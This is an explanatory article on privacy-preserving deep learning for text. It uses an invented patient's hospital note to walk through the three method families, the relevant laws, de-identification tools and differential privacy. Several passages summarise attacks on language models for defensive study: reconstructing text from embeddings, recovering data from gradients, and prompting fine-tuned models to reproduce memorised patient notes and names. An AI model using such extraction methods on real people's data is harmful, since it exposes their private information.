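# Privacy-preserving deep learning for text: data safeguarding, trusted and verification methods

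## The three families and what each protects against

Privacy-preserving deep learning for text covers methods for training and running neural networks on text while limiting what anyone can learn about the people who wrote it or appear in it. Hospitals, banks, courts and email providers all hold such text, and laws restrict what they may do with it. The best known are the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) and, for American medical records, the Health Insurance Portability and Accountability Act (HIPAA).

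Text is harder to protect than a table. You can remove names from a spreadsheet by deleting the name column, but in a letter a name may appear anywhere, and the remaining words may reveal it even after it is deleted. Sousa and Kern (2022) note in *How to Keep Text Private?* that when a place name is deleted, the description around it can still identify the place.

A privacy-enhancing technology is any technique that limits what personal data a system reveals while keeping the system useful. By 2020 researchers had tried many of these on text, from redaction to encryption, but Sousa and Kern found no agreed way to sort them. They proposed three families: data safeguarding methods, trusted methods and verification methods. The division is useful mainly because each family protects against different people looking at different things.

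### A hospital and one of its notes

Suppose a hospital wants a language model to sort its discharge notes and briefly summarize each one. One note, about an invented patient, reads: "Mrs Keller, 47, a judge from Graz, was admitted on 3 March with hepatitis B."

The name is a direct identifier, a detail that identifies one person by itself. Strictly, only the full name would qualify, because Keller is a common surname, but anyone protecting the note would treat the surname as one too. The age, profession, town and date are indirect identifiers, which many people share but which can single someone out in combination. *Memorization in Large Language Models in Medicine* (2025) counts professions among the details that can identify a patient indirectly, along with the names of hospitals and clinicians. Graz cannot have many 47-year-old women who are judges, and probably only one of them went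 into hospital on 3 March. Hepatitis B is the sensitive information that these details would link to her.

A language model is a neural network that predicts missing or following words from the words around them. Its behaviour depends on a very large set of adjustable numbers, called weights, which it learns in training. For each training example, the network computes an output, a formula measures the error in that output, and an algorithm works backwards through the layers to find the gradient, which is how each weight must change to reduce the error. Few hospitals would train a model from scratch. Most would take one that a company had already trained on huge amounts of general text and fine-tune it, which means continuing the training on their own notes.

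Inference is the use of the model after training. The model takes in text and produces an output, but its weights don't change. The difference matters a lot for Mrs Keller, because a note in the training data helps set the weights, and the model may later output parts of it. A note processed only at inference doesn't affect the weights, though the operator's logs may keep it.

The model represents text internally as embeddings. An embedding is a list of numbers that represents a word, sentence or whole document, and texts with similar meanings get similar lists. The hospital might keep one embedding per note, so that a doctor who searches for "liver infection" finds Mrs Keller's note even though those words never occur in it.

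### Two questions and sixteen groups

Sousa and Kern sort every method by where in the process it protects privacy, which determines its family, and by the technology it uses.

Data safeguarding methods change the text, or the vectors made from it, before others use it for training or inference. Trusted methods protect text while a model is being trained or run, in settings where some party or machine is not trusted. The name can be confusing because it describes methods for settings that lack trust. It also doesn't refer to trusted hardware, for which the review has no group. Verification methods check text or models for sensitive content, leaks or other privacy risks, mostly after the other work is done, but don't remove anything themselves.

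Sousa and Kern searched the main scholarly libraries with 120 search strings. Each string combined one of five words for privacy, one of 24 words for methods and dangers (including "menace" and "peril"), and a list of terms for language processing. The searches returned 2,123 records. Sousa and Kern excluded work from before 2016, work that did not concern text, and work without a neural network or word-embedding model, and they favoured long papers from leading venues. That left 63 works, published from 2016 to 2020, with fewer than a tenth of them from the first two years. The selection closed in February 2021, so the language models in these works belong to the generation of BERT and GPT-2, and the division into three families is older than the chat services that most people now associate with the term "language model".

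The 63 works fall into three categories, seven sub-categories and sixteen groups. Data safeguarding has 27 works in three sub-categories (secure sharing, feature transformation and feature filtering). Trusted methods have 14 works in two sub-categories, one for cloud services and one for computation spread over several parties. Verification has 22 works, also in two sub-categories.

| Family | Group | Works | What the methods do |
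|---|---|---|---|
| Data safeguarding | De-identification | 5 | Find names, dates and similar details and put a tag or an invented substitute in their place |
| | Anonymisation | 3 | Strip out whatever could lead back to a person, often leaving a code such as "xxxx" |
| | Differential privacy | 4 | Add measured random noise, so that one record or one input can change the odds of any output only a little |
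| | Representation learning | 3 | Build embeddings that keep what a task needs and hide private attributes |
| | Debiasing | 5 | Take stereotypes, mostly about gender, out of embeddings |
| | Adversarial learning | 7 | Train a model against a second network that tries to guess private attributes from its embeddings |
| Trusted | Federated learning | 6 | Train a shared model on data that stays with its owners, who send only model updates |
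| | Model adaptation | 2 | Alter a model or its training to fit legal or technical limits on the data |
| | Multi-party computation | 1 | Let several parties compute a joint result without showing each other their inputs |
| | Transfer learning | 3 | Reuse a trained model for a new task or institution without handing over the original text |
| | Encryption | 2 | Search or compute on text that stays encrypted |
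| Verification | Detection of confidential information | 8 | Flag sensitive passages, though six of the eight works measure social bias in models |
| | Authorship attribution | 4 | Work out from its style who wrote a text |
| | Authorship attribution of source code | 2 | Do the same for computer programs |
| | Compliance checkers | 4 | Test a model against data protection law or norms of fairness, for instance by checking whether its developer trained it on a given person's text |
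| | Detection of data disclosures | 4 | Find private details that people give away in posts, or attack embeddings and models to see what leaks |

A hospital's data protection officer would not count all of these methods as privacy protection. Debiasing might spare Mrs Keller a prejudiced decision, but it does not keep her diagnosis confidential. Several other groups of methods could also be placed in a different family.

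### Where the note is exposed

Sousa and Kern list more than fifteen threats and attacks, and trace the threats to the data, the model, and the arrangement of machines and parties that do the computing. For the hospital, it is more practical to consider the five positions from which someone could look at the note, and what exactly they would see from each.

**The shared dataset.** The hospital gives several thousand notes to a university for researchers to build models with. The adversary is then anyone who holds the file, including someone who receives a copy years later. They can read the text and compare it with everything else they know. Data safeguarding methods apply here because, once the hospital has shared the file, only changes made beforehand can protect the data.

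Deleting the name "Mrs Keller" stops a casual reader from identifying her, but not a colleague at the court who remembers that she was away in March. *DIRI* (2024) cites an older finding that gender, birth date and postal code, none of which identifies anyone alone, together single out 87% of people in the United States. It also tests re-identification, which means linking redacted text back to the person it concerns, by using a system based on large language models to match redacted clinical notes to patients in a database of several thousand. Even when every identifier that current tools detect was masked, the system named the right patient for 9% of the notes. It had a database of candidates to search, which a stranger would lack but a hospital's partners, insurers and former staff may well have. At that rate, a few hundred of several thousand patients would be identified.

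**The vectors sent to a server.** The hospital could instead keep the notes and send only their embeddings to a company that runs the search. The likely adversary is then the company itself, which is honest but curious, meaning that it follows the agreed procedure but also tries to learn what it can from what it sees. The company and any thief who copies its database see only rows of numbers, but those numbers can still reveal information about the notes.

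Embeddings are much more readable than that. In *How Much Do Modern Embeddings Reveal?*, Elaasar and Lopes (2026) reconstructed texts from the embeddings of three models. For text-embedding-3-small, a commercial model from OpenAI, they recovered 47.4% of short health-related instructions and 24.5% of general instructions exactly, ignoring capitals and stray spaces. The texts were 60 to 80 characters long, and the sentence about Mrs Keller has 76. Her chance of exposure is not necessarily 47.4%, since instructions about health are not clinical notes and a surname is probably harder to recover than a common word. Elaasar and Lopes also decline to infer a recovery rate for sensitive attributes from their results. Still, an attacker who recovers only "judge", "Graz" and "hepatitis" has almost everything needed to identify her and link her to the disease.

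In every reconstruction attack that *Embedding Inference Attack* (2026) compares, the attacker relies on either access to the embedding model or a set of leaked texts with their vectors. Getting access to a commercial model can be as simple as opening an account.

Two of the three families can help here. Data safeguarding methods can change each vector before it leaves the hospital, by adding noise or by training private attributes out of it. Trusted methods can encrypt the vectors so that the server searches them without decrypting them. Sousa and Kern list both noise and encryption as remedies for an honest-but-curious server. The choice depends on whether the hospital would rather lose some accuracy or some speed.

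**The training updates.** Three hospitals want to train one model, but none of them may hand over its notes. In federated learning, each hospital trains a copy of the model on its own notes and sends only the resulting model updates to a coordinator, who combines them. This avoids a shared dataset but creates a new exposure, because the coordinator sees updates that Mrs Keller's note helped to produce. In some arrangements, the other hospitals see them too.

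Sousa and Kern warn that the gradients in those updates may carry private information implicit in the local data. *The Right Tool for the Job* (Bellemans, Liao and colleagues, 2026) describes the general case, in which a party with access to a model's intermediate results, whether embeddings, gradients or the numbers passed between its layers, can work backwards to personal data that no output disclosed. The trusted family deals with this by having each hospital add noise to its updates or encrypt them before sending them. Differential privacy therefore appears in two families, depending on whether the noise is added to the text and its vectors or during training.

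**The server that runs the model.** The hospital may decide not to train a model and instead send each note to one that a company hosts. The adversary is then the operator, its staff, and anyone who breaks in. An ordinary server needs the note in plain text to summarise it, so the adversary can read everything in it, including the mention of hepatitis B, without having to reconstruct anything.

*A local language model layered with rule-based and neural detectors* (2026) notes that the strongest general language models are hosted services, and that data use agreements and institutional policy often bar hospitals from sending clinical notes to them. Companies are less careful with their data, and Bellemans and colleagues cite an estimate that nearly 10% of the prompts they send to generative AI systems contain confidential data.

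Trusted methods are designed to protect against this adversary. The server can compute on encrypted text, or several servers can each hold a share of it that is meaningless on its own. A newer option is hardware that produces attestation, which is signed evidence of the software it is running. Each has drawbacks, and Bellemans and colleagues suspect that computing on encrypted text would be prohibitively slow for large language models. A hospital can instead run a smaller model on its own machines. This removes the outside operator, and so most of the reason to use trusted methods, but the model is weaker.

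**The finished model's answers.** In the last case, the hospital fine-tunes a model on its own notes, using only computers it controls, and opens the model to staff. The adversary is now anyone who can type a question, and they see only the model's answers.

In *Clinically Grounded Privacy Evaluation of Medical LMs*, Ronaghi, Tonekaboni and colleagues (2026) continued training an open model on 378,035 identifiable notes from 26,948 patients of American family practices, then prompted it with different amounts of information about a patient. The details that made the difference were the patient's name and date of birth, the date of the last visit, the provider's name and the practice's location, all of which fit on an appointment reminder. With these details, 95.9% of the model's outputs contained at least one passage of 30 or more tokens (words or pieces of words) copied from that patient's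 notes. On average, these outputs drew on nearly three different notes.

The outputs also revealed diagnoses. They separated patients with and without a diagnosis at 0.91 for abortion and 0.82 for HIV, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. An attacker who knew only public facts, such as age, occupation and number of children, averaged 0.53 over six diagnoses. To check whether the model was inferring a likely illness from the prompt, Ronaghi and colleagues ran the same test on similar patients whose notes it had never processed. When the prompt included the appointment details, the model did far worse on these patients.

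These figures are close to a worst case. Ronaghi and colleagues trained the model only on data from patients with at least one sensitive diagnosis, left the names in, and tested it without the further training that turns a text predictor into a chat assistant. Of the copied tokens, 36% were boilerplate such as "negative for chest pain", but the other 64% would still reveal a great deal of medical history to someone who had only a patient's appointment reminder.

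A study from Munich is closer to the invented hospital. In *Unintended Memorization of Sensitive Information in Fine-Tuned Language Models*, Szep, Marin Ruiz and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned models on 26,306 German discharge summaries to write follow-up care plans. Patients' names appeared in the inputs but never in the text the models had to produce, so a hospital might reasonably have expected the models to ignore them. The attack prompted the models with the words just before a name in the training data, plus the name's first letter. A small model with a billion parameters completed 91 names correctly after fine-tuning, compared with 25 before.

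The 25 must have been guesses, since that model had never seen the summaries. Both totals came from only 15 distinct names, and fine-tuning did not consistently raise the count in models of eight billion parameters or more. So names that appear only in the inputs can leak, but fairly few did in this test, far fewer than one might expect from the American figures.

The hospital learns all of this through verification methods. If the results are bad, it has to fix the problem with a method from one of the other two families, either by redacting the text better before training or by limiting what the model can learn from it.

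### Why one family cannot stand in for another

Encryption is the protection people most often overrate. It controls who can watch the computation but doesn't affect what the resulting model contains. Suppose the hospital kept every note encrypted throughout fine-tuning, so that no operator could read them. If the encryption works as intended, training produces practically the same weights as it would have without it. Once the hospital decrypts the model and puts it to use, someone holding an appointment reminder can get it to complete Mrs Keller's note just as easily as if the training had not been encrypted.

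Redaction fails in a different place, at the hosted server. If "Mrs Keller" is removed, the server still receives the date, the diagnosis and the description of a 47-year-old judge from Graz. Redaction should help with the finished model, and Ronaghi and colleagues accept that their figures may overstate the risk for anyone who redacts first. But they add that occupation, geography and family relationships can still leave sensitive facts recoverable. A stricter redactor could remove those details too, but each deletion takes out something the summary might need.

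Testing a model does not remove private data from it. If an audit extracts Mrs Keller's diagnosis, the hospital learns about the leak, but the diagnosis is still in the model. A clean audit is limited evidence of safety because it shows only that the attacks someone tried did not work. If Ronaghi and colleagues had tried public facts alone, they would have found diagnoses at close to chance and might have passed the model as safe. They reached the opposite conclusion because they also used five details from a reminder.

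Saha and Sinha (2025), in *A Study of Privacy-preserving Language Modeling Approaches*, also conclude that no single approach protects against every kind of attack, though they use four classes instead of three families: differential privacy, private representations, unlearning and data preprocessing. Preprocessing cannot guarantee that all personal details are removed. Differential privacy in training does not fully prevent attackers from reconstructing text at inference. Private representations help at inference but do not guarantee protection against other attacks. Because the two surveys classify the methods differently and still find the same gaps, the gaps are unlikely to be a product of the classification.

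So the hospital will probably need a combination of protections. Its options depend on what it controls, which Bellemans and colleagues divide into the training data, the model's weights or only the prompts. A hospital that rents a model over the internet cannot train it with differential privacy, because it does not do the training. It can redact its prompts, or look for a provider that offers encryption or attestation. A hospital that fine-tunes its own model has more choices but also more to get wrong, since one protection can create a new exposure, as federated learning does with its updates. Bellemans and colleagues argue, in a position paper without an experiment, that engineers still lack a detailed guide for matching particular threats to suitable protections. The complaint is fair, because the hospital can use the three families to narrow its search but must still work out which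 method to use, at what strength, and in what order.

None of the sixteen groups in the three families deals with private information that a model has made up. Suppose the summariser writes that Mrs Keller has HIV. No note contained this, so there was nothing to redact or encrypt, and a search for memorised text would find no match. Bellemans and colleagues describe the same problem with a staff chatbot that invents a fact about an employee. The employee cannot have the record corrected, because no record exists, and deleting one bad answer does not prevent another.

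## Removing identifying details from text before it is shared

Before the hospital gives its notes to the university, it has to remove the identifying details. It lists the kinds of detail to remove, finds every instance in the notes, decides what to replace each one with, and then measures how easily someone could still identify the patients. Researchers have worked mostly on finding the details, but recent tests suggest that choosing what to list matters at least as much.

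### What has to go

*Explaining de-identification* (Rijo, 2026) describes the purpose of de-identification as legal rather than technical, because the law regulates data that identifies a person. American and European law define such data quite differently.

An American hospital can de-identify patient records under HIPAA in two ways. Under Safe Harbor, it removes 18 types of detail about the patient and the patient's relatives, employers and household, and it must not actually know that someone could identify the patient from what remains. Under Expert Determination, a person with statistical training analyses the data, concludes that the recipient has only a very small chance of identifying anyone, and documents the reasoning.

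The Safe Harbor list is easy to apply but leaves many personal details in the text. *De-identification of Patient Notes with Recurrent Neural Networks* (Dernoncourt, Lee and colleagues, 2016) compares it with the longer lists that researchers use. Safe Harbor covers names, contact details, record numbers, places smaller than a state, and the day and month of any date. It does not cover professions or ages under 90. In an American hospital, Mrs Keller's note would lose her name, town and admission date but still describe a 47-year-old judge with hepatitis B. The university could easily work out the town because it knows which hospital sent the file.

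Suppose Graz has 150 judges, half of them women, with ages spread evenly over 35 years. About two of them would be 47-year-old women. The 150 is invented, but Graz would need more than twice as many judges for five women to fit the description. A statistical expert would probably refuse to approve the note. The note might also fail Safe Harbor, even though it contains none of the listed identifiers, because a hospital that had made this calculation could hardly say it knew of no way to identify the judge.

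The GDPR has no such list. Under recital 26, an explanatory passage in the regulation, a person is identifiable if the data holder or anyone else could single them out, directly or indirectly, by means reasonably likely to be used, given the cost, time and available technology. Otherwise, the data is anonymous and the GDPR does not apply to it.

The GDPR still applies to pseudonymous data. The holder of such data has replaced the names with codes or something similar, and can link the data to a person only by using additional information that it keeps separately. If the hospital changes "Keller" to "Patient 4071" and locks away the list of codes, the note is pseudonymous. Destroying the list would not make the note anonymous, because the text would still describe a 47-year-old judge from Graz. Software vendors often call this kind of redaction "anonymisation", but a hospital should not take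 the word as a legal assurance.

For years it was unclear whether coded data counted as personal for a recipient who had no access to the codes. In September 2025, the EU Court of Justice ruled in *EDPS v SRB* that such data is not automatically personal data for everyone who holds it. The case concerned comments that an EU banking agency had passed to a consultancy under codes instead of names. The European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the national regulators, followed the court in July 2026 with its *Guidelines 02/2026 on Anonymisation* (2026). Under the guidelines, the same dataset can be personal data for one party and anonymous for another, as the law firm Sidley explains in *EDPB Publishes Draft Guidelines on Anonymisation* (2026).

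So the coded notes might be personal data for the hospital but anonymous for the university. That would help with a note about a 47-year-old shop assistant, but probably not with Mrs Keller's, because the university could look for the judge without seeing the list of codes.

The EDPB's guidelines are still a draft, and it took comments on them until 30 October 2026. SKW Schwarz (2026), a German law firm, expected many submissions because EU lawmakers were also discussing GDPR changes affecting the concept of personal data. A dataset can also stop being anonymous without anyone altering it. Van Bael & Bellis' *Anonymisation Key Takeaways from the EDPBs Draft Guidelines* (2026) includes a recommendation to reassess anonymised datasets periodically, since AI may keep making re-identification easier.

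### Finding the details

Removing identifying details by hand is slow and unreliable. Dernoncourt and colleagues cite a study in which 14 clinicians searched about 130 notes for such details, and individual clinicians found between 63% and 94% of them. At the pay rates of an earlier project, having two people read the 100 million words in one American intensive-care database would have cost at least $500,000.

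Most automatic systems treat the search as sequence labelling, splitting the note into tokens and giving each token one label. *Re-examination of Rule-Based Methods in Deidentification of Electronic Health Records* (Zhao, Yang and colleagues, 2020) illustrates a scheme in which B marks the first token of an identifying detail, I marks a token that continues it, and O marks everything else. In Mrs Keller's note, "Keller" should get B-NAME, "47" B-AGE, "judge" B-PROFESSION and "Graz" B-LOCATION. The date takes two labels, B-DATE for "3" and I-DATE for "March".

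The simplest way to assign the labels is with hand-written rules, such as patterns for phone numbers and dictionaries of names and places. Rules are easy to inspect and correct, but they work badly on nearly everything without a fixed format. Zhao and colleagues report on a system with one pattern each for standardised details such as phone numbers and email addresses. Almost 98% of what it flagged was correct, but it found only 1.64% of all the identifying details in the test notes. Rules also have trouble with context. For example, a dictionary entry for "Parkinson" would remove both the patient's name in "Mr. Parkinson" and the diagnosis in "Parkinson's disease".

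A trained tagger learns the labels from notes that people have already marked up. Two clinical systems from 2017 made neural networks the standard method. Dernoncourt and colleagues' system represents each token both as a word and as a string of characters, which helps with misspellings such as "Khazakhstani". A recurrent layer adds context by carrying information along the sentence in both directions, and the network then computes a probability for every possible label. The last layer scores the labels of the whole sentence together by adding up their individual probabilities and a learned score for each pair of neighbouring labels, so that a postcode, for example, becomes more likely straight after a state.

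Liu and colleagues built the other system, described in *De-identification of clinical notes via recurrent neural network and conditional random field* (2017). It uses a classifier to combine the results of three trained taggers, then adds what a set of hand-written rules has found, so that one component can catch what another misses.

Dernoncourt and colleagues reached a recall of 97.4% on i2b2 2014, a standard set of 1,304 American notes. Zhao and colleagues report 93.8% for Liu and colleagues' system on the same notes. The gap is at least partly due to different counting methods. In the 93.8% figure, a detail counts as found only if the system got its start, end and category right. The 97.4% figure is based on single tokens, regardless of category, and covers only the types on the HIPAA list.

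Dernoncourt and colleagues also reported 99.25% on a set of intensive-care notes, but that number is probably too high. They created the answer key by checking what an older rule-based system had flagged, so anything that system had missed could not count against the new one. They believed the older system had missed almost nothing.

Even a system that removes 97.4% of identifying tokens would have a 41% chance of leaving at least one in a note that contains 20, if its misses were independent.

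A system's recall at one hospital is also a rather poor predictor of its recall at another. Dernoncourt and colleagues ran a freely available tagger on both sets of notes, and it found 97% of the identifying tokens in one and 76% in the other. In *Customization scenarios for de-identification of clinical notes*, Hartman, Howell and colleagues (2020) attribute the slow adoption of such systems to uncertainty about how well they will perform on new data.

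Taggers built on BERT and similar models have since replaced the 2017 networks. Sousa and Kern describe one for Spanish clinical records that needed no hand-made features and lost little accuracy when trained on less data. Many organisations now use general-purpose tools such as Microsoft's Presidio, which combines a tagger with rules.

The newest option is to give a large language model the note and ask for the same note with the personal details masked, perhaps using a ready-made prompt such as Anthropic's PII Purifier. This requires no labelled training notes, and the model can use the context of the whole document. But the model writes the note out again instead of labelling it, so it can also change words that should stay the same. And unless the hospital runs the model on its own machines, it has to send the note out with the names still in it.

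### What to put in their place

The table shows four ways to treat Mrs Keller's note. The first three assume a detector that follows the HIPAA list.

| Choice | The note afterwards |
|---|---|
| Masking | "Mrs xxxx, 47, a judge from xxxx, was admitted on xxxx with hepatitis B." |
| Category labels | "Mrs NAME, 47, a judge from TOWN, was admitted on DATE with hepatitis B." |
| Surrogates | "Mrs Huber, 47, a judge from Linz, was admitted on 12 March with hepatitis B." |
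| Rewriting | "A woman in her forties with a professional job was admitted in spring with hepatitis B." |

Masking reveals the least about the removed text, but the result is hard to read and hard for a model to learn from. Category labels preserve sentence structure. With either method, any name the detector misses is easy to spot. If it replaces nine names in a letter and misses the tenth, readers can tell that the tenth is real.

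Surrogates avoid this problem, because a reader cannot tell a missed name from the invented ones around it. The hospital has to use the same invented name for a patient throughout, and should move all of that patient's dates by the same number of days so that the intervals stay correct. If it keeps a table linking real names to invented ones, the notes are pseudonymous under the GDPR. A surrogate can also harm someone other than the patient. Linz may well have a 47-year-old judge, and the altered note would appear to give her diagnosis.

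*SurrogateShield* (Jathanna, 2026) compared surrogates with category labels in questions that people might send to a chatbot. The versions with surrogates scored 94.85% for similarity in meaning to the originals, and the versions with labels scored 81.59%. A language model that tried to recover the original details recovered none from the surrogates in 100 questions, and 1.53% from the labels. The test was small, was run by the system's own developer, and doesn't show whether either version would be more useful to a doctor. The similarity measure also tends to give a higher score to a sentence with a false name than to one with a label.

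If the detector's list omits age and profession, the first three choices all keep "47, a judge" in the text. Rewriting the note removes the combination, but only because the person who rewrote it realised that her job was a risk.

### Measuring the risk that remains

Developers usually judge these tools by recall, the share of identifying details removed, which gives every detail the same weight. Mrs Keller's note has five: surname, age, profession, town and date. A tool that misses only her surname scores 80%, as does one that misses only her age, but readers learn from the first tool's output that a Mrs Keller has hepatitis B, and from the second's only that a 47-year-old woman does.

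In *RAT-Bench*, Krčo, Yao and colleagues (2026) measured how many people an attacker could still identify. They started with US census microdata, which are individual survey records without names, and used nine indirect identifiers: state, gender, date of birth, race, marital status, education, employment status, occupation and citizenship. For each test person, they drew five of the nine and kept the person only if those five would lead to the right individual with a probability above 90%. They then added one invented direct identifier, such as a phone number or an email address.

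GPT-4.1 turned each profile into a medical consultation, a chatbot conversation or a meeting transcript. It wrote one version with the details in standard form and another with them in non-standard form, such as slang, odd formatting or partial masking. A third version left out the direct identifier and only implied the indirect ones. The main test used 100 people.

Krčo and colleagues ran 12 tools on these texts and used GPT-4.1 as the attacker, to guess each detail from the remaining text. They counted a person as re-identified if GPT-4.1 recovered the direct identifier. Otherwise, they used a statistical model of the US population to estimate the probability that the correctly guessed indirect identifiers would point to the right person, and counted the person as re-identified if that probability was above one in five. In effect, a probability above one in five means that fewer than five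 people share those details. Krčo and colleagues took this threshold from official guidance on releasing data, including the British standard for health records.

Averaged over the tools, the attacker re-identified 44% of the people when their details appeared in standard form and 69% when they appeared in nonstandard form. When the text only implied the details, the rate was 28%, only slightly below the 32% with no tool. Every test person was, like Mrs Keller, easy to single out from the start, so the rates would be lower for an average patient.

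In standard text, the tools removed most of the direct identifiers, and the remaining risk came mainly from the indirect ones. In non-standard text, several taggers also missed direct identifiers. Krčo and colleagues describe prompted language models as generally more robust on non-standard text, but their figures support this only weakly. The five combinations of prompt and model average 67% on such text, and the six taggers average 68%. Results vary far more within each group than between the two averages. The best prompted model is clearly better at leaving the rest of the text unchanged. Azure, a Microsoft service, had the lowest risk overall but often deleted words that identified nobody.

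The results also depend on language. On a subset of the standard texts, Presidio left 48% of people identifiable in English, 88% in Spanish and 86% in Chinese, while GPT-4.1 left 24% to 26% identifiable in each language. Krčo and colleagues did not test German, which a hospital in Graz would use.

In *Localizing Text Anonymization for Trustworthy AI*, Chew, Yao and colleagues (2026) rebuilt the test for Malaysia using local census data, identity-card and tax numbers, and transcripts in Malaysian English and Bahasa Malaysia. They also added OpenAI's Privacy Filter, a newer tool. The table gives the percentage of people re-identified, with standard mentions before the slash and non-standard ones after it.

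| Tool | United States | Malaysian English | Bahasa Malaysia |
|---|---|---|---|
| Azure | 22 / 33 | not tested | not tested |
| Presidio | 41 / 77 | 40 / 50 | 52 / 28 |
| Scrubadub (tagger and rules) | 37 / 89 | 64 / 72 | 68 / 61 |
| OpenAI Privacy Filter | not tested | 18 / 59 | 42 / 83 |
| Language model with the PII Purifier prompt | 26 / 58 | 21 / 24 | 20 / 37 |
| Language model with the Rescriber prompt | 45 / 76 | 21 / 31 | 8 / 37 |

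The columns are not strictly comparable because the American figures for the two prompts come from GPT-4.1 and the Malaysian ones from Claude Haiku 4.5, and the attacker also changed. Within the Malaysian English column, Privacy Filter did best on standard mentions, but its rate more than tripled on non-standard ones. A hospital that tested it only on neatly typed phone numbers would therefore overestimate how well it works.

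Presidio achieved its 28% in Bahasa Malaysia by deleting so much of the text that little was left for the attacker, or anyone else, to use. Chew and colleagues measured the overlap in wording between the original and redacted versions on a scale from 0 to 1. Presidio averaged 0.17 in that language, compared with 0.92 for the PII Purifier prompt.

### Rewriting against an attacker

If a language model can guess Mrs Keller's profession from a redacted note, the hospital can use the same ability to protect her. The iterative anonymiser, a method from 2025, uses one model call to try to infer personal attributes from the text and a second to rewrite the passages that revealed them, usually in more general terms. It then repeats the process. Krčo and colleagues and later researchers have tested this method.

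The anonymiser works very well with the right list. When Krčo and colleagues gave it the exact 15 kinds of detail they would test, the re-identification rate fell to 2% for standard mentions and 18% for non-standard ones. With only five of the 15, chosen at random, the rates were 44% and 64%. With the general list that Presidio uses, they were 56% and 84%, worse than Presidio itself. So the loop of guessing and rewriting does little to hide details that nobody thought to list. A list for hospital notes would surely contain names and dates, but might omit a rare hobby or a local accident that made the news.

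An attacker who can search the web will use such details, and language-model agents can already unmask pseudonymous internet users on a large scale. *LLM Anonymization Against Agentic Re-Identification* (Li, Wen and Li, 2026) presents AURA, a defence designed for this kind of attacker. AURA starts with a list of eight standard attributes, and a model with web search adds anything else in the text that could identify the person. AURA then runs the iterative anonymiser with the longer list, but only to find which passages it changes. It masks those passages in the original, generates several sets of replacements, and keeps the candidate that leaks the least, breaking ties by how much useful detail each one preserves.

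They tested it on interviews with real people about how they use AI. From 1,250 published transcripts, they took the 53 in which an earlier web-search attack had found a specific person or a small group, with evidence that experts could verify. They processed these transcripts with each method and had three models search the web for the interviewees. To measure how useful the processed text remained, they counted how many of 4,758 pairs a reader could still recover from it. Each pair combined a fact about the interviewee with something the person had said.

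| Method | Re-identified, out of 53 | Useful detail kept |
|---|---|---|
| Presidio | 26–40 | 95.6% |
| One rewrite, detailed prompt | 23–33 | 96.5% |
| One rewrite, minimal prompt | 11–18 | 87.0% |
| Iterative anonymiser | 10–12 | 66.3% |
| AURA with the extended list | 0–7 | 72.0–76.1% |

The re-identification ranges cover the three attackers. The detailed prompt, which specified what to change and what to preserve, protected people less well than the minimal one, apparently because the model preserved too much. AURA did best on privacy and kept more detail than the iterative anonymiser. But it was not clearly safer than the anonymiser when it used only the eight standard attributes, so most of the privacy gain seems to come from its longer list of attributes.

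Replacing words at random, with a mathematical limit on what the output can reveal, reduced the count to zero at the strongest setting but also removed all the useful detail. AURA offers no such limit. Its results hold for three attackers in 2026, and Li and colleagues warn that stronger attackers may expose further risks.

Their test is more convincing for the hospital than one with invented people because the interviewees exist and the attackers had to find them with an ordinary web search. But the 53 were unusually exposed, many of them probably had a visible professional life online, and none of them confirmed the match. A typical patient is harder to find, though a judge may not be.

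### What the notes lose

Some of the loss is unnecessary. When Dernoncourt and colleagues checked the rule-based system used on their intensive-care notes, 15% of the passages it had flagged identified nobody. Such a passage may be a disease named after a person, or a measurement that looks like a date. Better detection reduces this kind of loss without weakening privacy.

The rest is harder to avoid, because the same detail can identify a patient and matter to her care. Mrs Keller's admission date shows how long after her first symptoms she came to hospital. Her profession has little to do with hepatitis B, but if she were a nurse, it might explain how she caught it. Sousa and Kern make a similar point about Obeid and colleagues' comparison of classifiers trained on original and de-identified clinical notes. They write that dates may improve the classification and also expose the patient.

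Rewriting can introduce errors. In a separate check by human raters, Li and colleagues found that 86.9% of AURA's rewrites were faithful to the original. That rate is probably acceptable for an interview study, but a hospital would want to know what went wrong in the others, because replacing "hepatitis B" with "a liver infection" omits the specific diagnosis, while replacing it with "hepatitis C" gives the wrong one.

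The hospital has to test on its own task whether a clinical model trained on the altered notes would still work, because neither the overlap in wording nor the recovery of facts from interviews shows this. To sort discharge notes by department, it could drop Mrs Keller's age, profession and town and lose almost nothing useful. But a university that wants to study how hepatitis B spreads through different occupations needs the profession. The hospital could give it "works in the legal system" instead of "judge", a ten-year age band instead of "47", and no town, and would then have to recount how many women in its area fit the description.

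## Adding random noise to text under a privacy budget

Redaction only works if someone recognises that a detail is risky. Differential privacy doesn't depend on that judgement. It mathematically limits how much one person's data, or one input, can change the probabilities of a mechanism's outputs, whatever the attacker already knows. The hospital would not have to decide whether "judge" identifies Mrs Keller, because it would add noise to every word. It is difficult to add enough noise to protect a note and still leave it worth reading.

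### What epsilon measures

Suppose the hospital wants to know how many of 10,000 former patients have hepatitis B, and the patients would rather not say. The hospital can use randomised response, a survey technique from 1965. Each patient flips a coin in private and answers truthfully if the coin lands heads. If it lands tails, the patient flips again and says "yes" for heads and "no" for tails. Patients therefore give the true answer 75% of the time.

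A single "yes" doesn't prove that a patient has the disease, but the hospital can still estimate how many patients have it. If nobody had the disease, the coin flips would produce about 2,500 yeses. Each infected patient raises the expected number by half a yes, so from 3,000 yeses the hospital would estimate that about 1,000 patients are infected.

A patient with hepatitis B says "yes" with a probability of 75%, and one without it with a probability of 25%, so a "yes" is three times as likely from the first. Differential privacy limits this ratio. Habernal (2021), in *When differential privacy meets NLP*, gives the standard definition: a randomised mechanism M is ε-differentially private if, for any two neighbouring inputs x and y and any output z,

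Pr[M(x) = z] ≤ e^ε × Pr[M(y) = z]

The privacy budget is ε (epsilon), and a smaller ε gives stronger protection. The coins allow a ratio of 3, so their ε is ln 3, or about 1.1. If a colleague thinks there is a 10% chance that Mrs Keller has hepatitis B, her "yes" can raise that to 25% at most. At ε = 10, only about one answer in 22,000 would be false, so her "yes" would make the colleague almost certain that she has it.

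Two properties of this definition matter for text. First, budgets add up, so if Mrs Keller answers twice with fresh coins, the total is 2 ln 3 and the ratio can reach 9. Second, later processing of the output cannot weaken the guarantee, as long as it doesn't use the original data.

### Central and local noise

In the central setting, the hospital holds all the notes and adds noise only to what it computes from them. Neighbouring inputs are two datasets that differ in one patient's record. Mrs Keller's record changes a count of hepatitis patients by at most one, so a little noise hides her contribution. Developers who add noise during training usually use this setting too.

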